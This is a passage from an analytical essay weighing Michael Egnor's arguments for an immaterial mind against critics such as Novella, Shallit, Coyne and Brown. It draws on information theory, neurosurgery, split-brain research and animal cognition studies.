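Shannon's measure can't rank the two pictures until someone specifies their source. Suppose a picture is a grid of a million dots, each black or white, and every pattern is equally likely. Then any picture takes a million bits to record, whether it shows Rushmore, Fuji or television static. If the pictures instead come from a tourist who nearly always photographs one of the two mountains, a picture of the other is more surprising and takes more bits.

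Kolmogorov complexity gives each picture a value, but that value depends on fine detail. A clear sky compresses better than a forest, so a hazy photograph of Rushmore could easily be less complex than a sharp one of Fuji. On the podcast, Marks correctly pointed out that a 3D printer would need a longer program to make a bust of Lincoln than to make a bowling ball. But an uncarved boulder might need an even longer program if the printer had to reproduce every crack. Fuji's shape is likewise simple only if its surface detail is ignored.

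His DVD example has a similar problem. The frames of a film resemble one another, so *Braveheart* has a shorter description than the noise and, by Kolmogorov's measure, contains less information.

### Specified complexity

An unsigned blog post, *save* (2014), makes this the main objection to Shallit. Instructions for building an aeroplane and a stretch of noise might compress to the same length, but only the instructions help anyone build an aeroplane. Nor does the owner of a dictionary learn much from a second copy with some letters changed at random. This closely resembles the example of the mutated gene. The post adds that many complexity researchers want a measure that is low for perfect order, low for pure noise and high for something in between. The physicist Jim Crutchfield calls this search "humpology".

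Shallit would accept most of this. He has pointed out that "yes" can mean a great deal in reply to a marriage proposal but has very little Kolmogorov complexity, while the results of a thousand coin flips have a lot of it and mean little. He objects to people who say that nature can't create information but don't give a measure on which that is true.

Some measures give white noise a low score, where earlier ones gave it a high score. *Minimum Description Length Clustering to Measure Meaningful Image Complexity*, by Mahon and Lukasiewicz, isn't about this dispute, but it describes one such measure, which groups the points of an image into clusters and sets some points aside as outliers. But a photograph of Fuji isn't white noise, so there is no particular reason to expect one of Rushmore to score higher.

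Dembski's own proposal is specified complexity. Roughly, a thing has it if it is very improbable and also fits a pattern that someone could describe independently. Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2014), in *Algorithmic Specified Complexity*, start from the difference between Mount Rushmore and a random mountainside, and say that engineers lack a good method for quantifying it. They offer a version built on Kolmogorov's theory:

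ASC(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x | C)

P(x) is the probability that some chance process would produce x. K(x | C) is the length of the shortest program for x, given background knowledge C. Noise is improbable but takes a long program to describe, so it scores about zero. Mount Rushmore can score well because a viewer who already knows the presidents' faces can describe the carving more briefly.

But someone who knows Hokusai's prints of Mount Fuji could describe Fuji more briefly too. In ID the Future's *Algorithmic Specified Complexity Pt. 3* (2021), Ewert accepted that the result depends on context, giving the example of a gelatinous alien who had never seen a humanoid and might find no meaning in the faces. That is reasonable as a claim about meaning, but it makes the score depend on the viewer as well as the mountain.

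Shallit, who wrote a long critique of Dembski's theory with Wesley Elsberry, thinks the choice of P is a deeper problem. He says Dembski typically calculates as if a thing's letters had come up at random when a person made it, but nearly always uses its known history when no person was involved. Dembski can therefore find design or reject it almost at will.

Suppose the copied gene has no description shorter than 2,000 bits, and P gives every letter the same probability. Before duplication, the gene's score is about 2,000 − 2,000 = 0. After an exact duplication, −log₂ P doubles to 4,000 bits while the length of the program hardly changes, so the score rises to about 2,000. By this measure, the copying that Egnor dismissed creates far more information than the ten mutations did.

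A defender could answer that P should account for cells copying genes, which would remove most of the 2,000 bits. This correction is sensible, but it means that nobody can calculate a living thing's score without first knowing which natural processes might have produced it and how likely each result was. If P is right, the chance of scoring b bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵇ. A high score is therefore strong evidence against the process that P describes, but another natural process may still be responsible.

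Marks and Shallit agree that neither Shannon's theory nor Kolmogorov's measures meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats semantic information separately, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi defines as well-formed, meaningful and truthful data. So counting bits can't show whether a computer thinks. A successful measure of meaningful information probably couldn't show it either. Neither Egnor nor Shallit believes that a printed copy of *Hamlet* understands the play, but such a measure would presumably score it far above a page of random letters.

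## What neuroscience and animal studies show about abstract thought

### Where altruism is

In 2007 Egnor argued that ideas such as altruism have no mass, length, temperature or location. Because he thought ideas share no properties with matter, he found it hard to see how a brain alone could produce them. He asked readers to imagine surgeons dividing a living brain into eighths, then asked whether each piece would have an eighth of the altruism and make an eighth of the owner's yearly gift to charity.

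In Freethought Blogs' *Egnor*, Myers answered that nobody could cut up a heart and find the pumping in one piece, yet hearts pump blood without supernatural help. Pumping is something the parts do together. Novella (2007), in *More Dualism Nonsense from Michael Egnor*, added that "altruism" is an abstract word for patterns of mood, thought and behaviour that the brain produces.

Egnor assumes that a thing can't produce something it shares no properties with. The heart is a counterexample, since it produces a pulse rate, which has no mass or temperature either. As in the old argument about numbers, he also confuses an idea with the thinking of it. The brain has to produce only a person's thinking, which starts and stops at particular times. Egnor could reply that a physiologist can describe pumping completely in terms of muscle and blood, while no description of neurons includes what a thought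 is about. That is a better argument, but it is the argument from meaning and doesn't depend on mass or location.

Coyne (2015), in *So you don’t think people believe in dualistic free will?*, describes a narrower claim from Egnor, who now allowed that neurons could account for the thought of an apple, but not for the concept of "the Good". Egnor needs a reason other than mass for this distinction, because the thought of an apple has no more mass than the thought of the Good.

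### The challenge to name a failed prediction

In *Intelligent Design of the Brain*, published on 11 February, Novella (2008) asked for one prediction of strict materialism that has turned out false. He quoted this challenge four days later in *Dr. Egnor Misses the Point Again*. Egnor answered with the case of a 23-year-old woman studied by the neuroscientist Adrian Owen. Her doctors had diagnosed a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient has periods of wakefulness but shows no sign of awareness. In 2006 Owen's team put her in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each request produced the same pattern of activity as in healthy volunteers.

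Egnor reasoned that the standard tests had found no mind while the scan had found a normal one. He said materialism couldn't have passed every test if the tests contradicted each other. Novella (2008), in *Dr. Egnor Won't Give Up*, replied that the tests differ in sensitivity. A large telescope finds objects that a small one misses, and this doesn't discredit astronomy. He also pointed out that Owen was looking for any remaining awareness and had not compared the woman's whole mind with a healthy one.

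Novella is right. More simply, the case does not support the first of Egnor's five predictions of dualism, that some mental phenomena occur without brain function, because Owen's evidence that the woman was aware was the activity in her brain. The task also wasn't abstract in Egnor's sense, since imagining tennis means imagining particular movements. Understanding the request may have required intellect, but her surviving brain tissue could explain that too.

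In the 2024 conversation on Mind Matters, Egnor said that doctors can now converse through a scanner with about 40 per cent of such patients. The published figures are lower. In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues scanned 54 patients with vegetative or minimally conscious diagnoses. Five could change their brain activity on request, and one answered yes-or-no questions. Egnor also called the vegetative state the deepest level of coma. The blogger bblais, in *Dr. Egnor's bad arguments for the soul*, objects that Owen's work instead shows that doctors often give this diagnosis to patients who are far more aware.

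Novella's position is hard to test, though. He says that mind and brain match as far as the available tools can show, so he can blame the tools for any mismatch. Egnor predicted in 2008 that the match would be less than 100 per cent even after allowing for experimental error, but Novella complained that Egnor never said how large that error was. Neither man said how big a mismatch would settle the question.

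A clearer test would be a patient who reported checkable details from a period when her brain was inactive. Egnor thinks Pam Reynolds was such a patient. But the bone saw she described and the conversation she overheard came before the surgeons stopped her heart. bblais suggests that she was partly awake under the anaesthetic and that information she picked up later shaped her memory.

### Cause, experience and memory

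By January 2009 Egnor was saying that dualists and materialists both expect mind and brain to correlate, but disagree about causation. Novella (2009), in *Sorry, Egnor, Your Pillars Are Still Shattered*, replied that changing the brain physically, electrically or chemically changes the mind. Such changes are better evidence of causation than a correlation is, but they don't show that the brain is the whole cause. Cutting a violin's strings stops the music, but the music also needs a player. Egnor also cited Jeffrey Schwartz, who argues that mental states can alter brain states. Novella answered that if thinking is brain activity, this is just the brain acting on itself. Both views fit the evidence, but Egnor's adds a second cause, so he needs to find something that brain activity can't explain.

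In June 2008 Egnor had pointed to conscious experience, citing a 1995 paper in which David Chalmers described the "hard problem" of explaining why experience accompanies the brain's processing. Novella (2008) replied in *Michael Egnor, Cartesian Dualism, David Chalmers, and the Hard (non)Problem* that Chalmers looks for natural laws connecting experience with physical organisation. Chalmers even thinks that a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious. Novella went too far in calling Chalmers a materialist, because Chalmers holds that experience is a basic feature of the world that physics leaves out. But Novella was right that Chalmers's view doesn't support Egnor's.

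The hard problem of consciousness is also of little help to Egnor, because it is most obvious for pains, colours and smells, which he attributes to the brain. If a brain can produce pain in spite of the hard problem, the problem gives no special reason to doubt that a brain can produce arithmetic. Skeptics disagree about the hard problem too, though not in response to Egnor. Shermer (2026), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is an Insoluble One*, considers it insoluble, while Whittenberger (2026), in *Brain-Dependent Dualism*, replies that consciousness emerges when enough neurons are connected in the right way.

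In 2014 Egnor argued that a brain can't store memories because finding one would require a stored record of its location, which would require another record of that record's location, and so on forever. Novella (2014), in *Egnor Doubles Down on Incoherent Nonsense*, pointed out that computers retrieve stored information all the time. The regress stops in a computer because the circuits go straight to an address when they receive it. Novella added that a brain may not need addresses. It stores information in overlapping patterns of neurons, so one memory can set off another. The smell of chlorine might bring back a swimming lesson because some of the same neurons are involved in both.

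Egnor's regress argument fails, and there is also direct evidence that brains store memories. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues, who weren't answering Egnor, labelled neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a chamber. When they later used light to switch those neurons on in a different chamber, the mice froze. Egnor repeated his mistake about altruism when he said that memories can't be stored because they have no mass or location.

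### Electrodes, arithmetic and the will

Egnor's favourite evidence comes from Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon who operated on about 1,100 awake epilepsy patients. Penfield stimulated points on the brain to find which tissue he could safely remove. Egnor estimates that Penfield did this hundreds of thousands of times without once triggering mathematical or logical thought.

Penfield's results for memory make this less impressive. In a 1963 review with Phanor Perot, he reported stimulating the temporal lobes of 520 patients, only 40 of whom had an experience like a memory or a dream. He could also make patients cry out or interrupt their speech, but he couldn't make them speak a sentence. Egnor might say that the thought in a sentence is immaterial, but he probably wouldn't say that about the tongue movements needed to speak it.

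Warren Brown, a psychologist at Fuller Theological Seminary, reviewed *The Immortal Mind* for a Christian journal (Brown 2025, *Book Reviews*). He writes that the highest mental processes depend on large areas of the cortex working together, so he doesn't expect stimulating one point to produce them. bblais adds that reasoning takes many steps in order, which a burst of current doesn't supply.

Electrical stimulation of the brain can interfere with arithmetic, however. In 2002 Hugues Duffau and colleagues, operating on an awake patient with a tumour in the left parietal lobe, found that stimulating some spots disrupted multiplication and stimulating others disrupted subtraction. Egnor can accept this, because he agrees that reasoning requires a working brain. He is then left with the evidence that stimulation can stop a calculation but can't start one. That would probably be true even if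 the brain did all the calculating, since it is easier to interrupt a long process than to carry one out.

Epilepsy doesn't fit Egnor's account perfectly either. He says that seizures cause movements, perceptions, emotions and memories, and that nobody has ever had a "calculus seizure". Doctors have described patients whose seizures begin when they do arithmetic, and others whose seizures bring on "forced thinking", an intrusive idea they can't get rid of. Neither kind is a calculus seizure, but forced thinking doesn't clearly belong with the effects he lists.

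Penfield also sometimes asked patients to raise an arm, and at other times raised it himself by stimulating the brain with a current. The patients could always tell the difference, and Egnor infers that free will isn't in the brain. In *ID advocate Michael Egnor defends free will, misleads his audience*, Coyne (2026) answers that the patients were detecting who had caused a movement, which is different from exercising free will. He mentions a patient whose arm moved under stimulation and who said he was waving to a nurse. A 2009 experiment by Michel Desmurget, Angela Sirigu and colleagues is stronger evidence, because it shows that electrodes can produce at least the feeling of willing something. When the researchers stimulated the parietal lobes of awake patients, the patients felt a desire to move. With a stronger current, some believed they had moved although their muscles had been still.

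The other evidence about free will comes from Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s. Volunteers made a small movement whenever they liked and noted when they decided to. Electrical activity in their brains began to rise about a third of a second before the reported decision. But Libet held that people could still veto the movement, and Egnor says that no new brain wave accompanied the veto. Coyne cites a later experiment in which earlier brain activity differed according to whether people went on to act or held back. The researchers suggested that random fluctuations may be part of the cause. Electrodes on the scalp also pick up the combined activity of very many cells, so they could easily miss the activity behind a veto. Coyne's use of Libet has a weakness too, because in 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues argued that the early rise may itself be random fluctuation and not a decision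 that the brain has already made.

Coyne also rejects Egnor's claim that quantum physics leaves room for free will. He says that nobody's will controls the unpredictable behavior of electrons, and that someone who believes in an immaterial soul shouldn't need physics to support it. The second point isn't quite fair, because Egnor may only want to show that physics doesn't rule out free will. But even if physics leaves room for free will, that wouldn't show that a soul is acting.

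### What split-brain surgery leaves joined

Surgeons treat some severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Coyne (2020), in *The weirdness of split-brain experiments*, describes a patient who saw the word "key" to her left, so that only the right half of her brain received it. She said she had seen nothing, because speech usually depends on the left half. But her left hand, which the right half controls, picked out a key by touch. In another experiment, the right half of a patient's brain received an instruction to take a walk. He got up, and when the experimenter asked why, he said he wanted a drink. Coyne concludes that consciousness and will are products of physical processes.

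Egnor has performed split-brain surgery himself. In Mind Matters News' *Yes, Split Brains Are Weird, But Not the Way You Think* (2020), he replied that the surgery divides perception and movement but leaves the patient with one intellect and one will. He has since cited experiments from the 1980s in which Justine Sergent showed one arrow to each half of a patient's brain. He says the patients could almost always tell whether the two arrows pointed the same way. Since no part of the brain received both images, he thinks something immaterial must have compared them.

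Brown objects that the surgery separates only the two halves of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Deeper structures still connect the left and right sides. Egnor also cites a 1986 experiment in which Alice Cronin-Golomb showed one picture to one half of the brain and three to the other. Patients picked the related picture well above chance. But as bblais points out, Cronin-Golomb thought the information had crossed beneath the cortex. One half can also cue the other through the body, for example by making a movement that the other half notices.

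Egnor answers that these routes are slow and that Sergent found no delay, but simple reaction-time tests do show one. Information takes a few milliseconds to cross between the hemispheres in most people and tens of milliseconds in split-brain patients, which suggests that the patients' brains use a slower physical route.

Sergent's result is also in doubt. Tropical Synapses' *Split Brain Research Fails to Replicate Different Hemisphere Awareness After Corpus Callosotomy* (2017) reprints the abstract of a study by Yair Pinto and colleagues, whose work Egnor counts among his best evidence. Their two patients could not compare objects shown on opposite sides, but they could report, in speech or with either hand, that something had appeared on either side. Pinto's team concluded that the patients' perception was divided but their consciousness was not. This supports Egnor's description of the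 patients, but it doesn't show that their unity of consciousness is immaterial, because parts of their brains remain connected.

In 2025 Tyler Santander, Michael Miller and colleagues reported that about a centimetre of remaining fibres in the corpus callosum could keep the two halves of the brain working together normally. Egnor himself writes that surgeons usually cut only part of the corpus callosum.

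Egnor's explanation also doesn't easily account for the patient who was shown the word "key". If a single intellect had access to both halves of her brain, she should have known that she had seen a word. Egnor says that such patients know the word but can't say it, but this patient said she had seen nothing. Coyne's conclusion is also too strong, because one man's false explanation of why he stood up doesn't show that every feeling of choosing is an illusion.

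### Patients with little brain tissue

Egnor often describes a patient he calls Cindy. He says that about 80 per cent of her brain is missing and that she made the honour roll in high school. bblais thinks she probably has hydrocephalus. In that condition, fluid can squeeze brain tissue against the skull without replacing it, so the amount of fluid on a scan doesn't show how many neurons are left. Without her medical records, the diagnosis is a guess, but a reasonable one.

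Brown agrees that such patients are remarkable, but he attributes their abilities to the brain's backup systems and its plasticity, or capacity to reorganise itself. He and his students have studied people born without a corpus callosum and found lower creativity even in those with normal IQs. If creativity belongs to the intellect, the brain's wiring affects the intellect too, although Egnor could again say that the brain is necessary but not sufficient.

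Brown calls the book's reasoning a "soul of the gaps" argument. He says it ignores both emergent physicalism, the view that the mind arises from the living brain but isn't reducible to the brain's parts, and the many Christians who think human beings are wholly physical. By contrast, Dignitas' *Book Review* calls the analysis thoughtful, and Mind Matters News' *Surprisingly Polite Response to Non-Materialist Book on the Mind* (2025) describes a courteous discussion with Shermer and the neuroscientist Christof Koch.

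### Crows, baboons and the word "mercy"

Egnor says that only humans think abstractly. In 2019 Shallit answered that abstract thinking comes in degrees and varies widely among people, so natural selection could have produced it. He cited baboons and crows as animals that show some abstract thinking. Egnor replied that animals think only about concrete things. He challenged Shallit to say what, other than a physical object or a word, is in an animal's mind when it reasons about an abstract concept.

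In an experiment published in 2015, Anna Smirnova, Edward Wasserman and colleagues trained two hooded crows to look at a sample card and then choose the card that matched it in colour, shape or number. They then gave the birds a new kind of problem in which neither choice looked like the sample. If the sample showed two squares of the same size, the correct card showed two circles of the same size and the wrong card showed two circles of different sizes. The crows chose correctly more than three-quarters of the time, although nobody had trained them on this task.

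The crows had to respond to a relation between the shapes, because matching the shapes themselves wouldn't have worked. That is abstraction in Shallit's sense but not in Egnor's. Egnor's definition requires thinking about a universal without any particular thing in mind, and the crows always had cards in front of them.

Some results of this kind may also have a simpler explanation. In 2001 Joël Fagot, Wasserman and Michael Young reported that two baboons could match displays of 16 identical icons with each other, and likewise displays of 16 different ones, but did worse with fewer icons. A display of identical icons has a Shannon entropy of 0 bits, however many icons it has. A display of different icons has 4 bits if there are 16 of them, but only 1 bit if there are two. The baboons may have been judging how varied a display was, without any concept of sameness.

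Egnor's argument from language is no stronger. Some abstract thought may not need language, even if nobody can think about mercy without a word for it. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men whose brain damage had left them with severe language problems. The men had trouble telling who did what to whom in simple sentences, but they could still do arithmetic, including problems where the order of the numbers mattered. They had learned language before their injuries, so the study doesn't show that abstract thought can develop without it. Even if only human beings think abstractly, it doesn't follow that the ability is immaterial, since cooking is also unique to human beings and is a physical activity.

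### Whether the argument is circular

In a comment on Shallit's 2019 post, a reader called skeptico accused Egnor of defining reason as immaterial and then concluding that matter can't produce it. Novella had made a similar charge in 2014, when Egnor called memories "psychological things" and inferred that nothing could store them.

In his reply to Shallit, Egnor defines reason as the ability to think about universals, which leaves open whether a brain could have that ability. But he also defines it as "an immaterial power of thought", which assumes what he has to prove. He refers to Aristotle and later philosophers for the step from the first definition to the second, and quotes Edward Feser's statement that human beings have both material and immaterial powers. Neither the reference nor the quotation provides an argument that Shallit could examine.

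In 1992 the philosopher James Ross, who wasn't part of this dispute, published an argument that avoids this circularity. A calculator has only ever added numbers up to a certain size. Everything it has done fits the rule of addition, but it also fits countless other rules that give different answers for larger numbers. Ross concluded that nothing physical about the calculator makes it true that it is adding. He thought that a person who adds really is adding, so human understanding can't be wholly physical. But a person has only ever added a limited set of numbers too. Ross has to explain what makes it true that she means addition and not one of the other rules, and calling her thought immaterial doesn't explain it.
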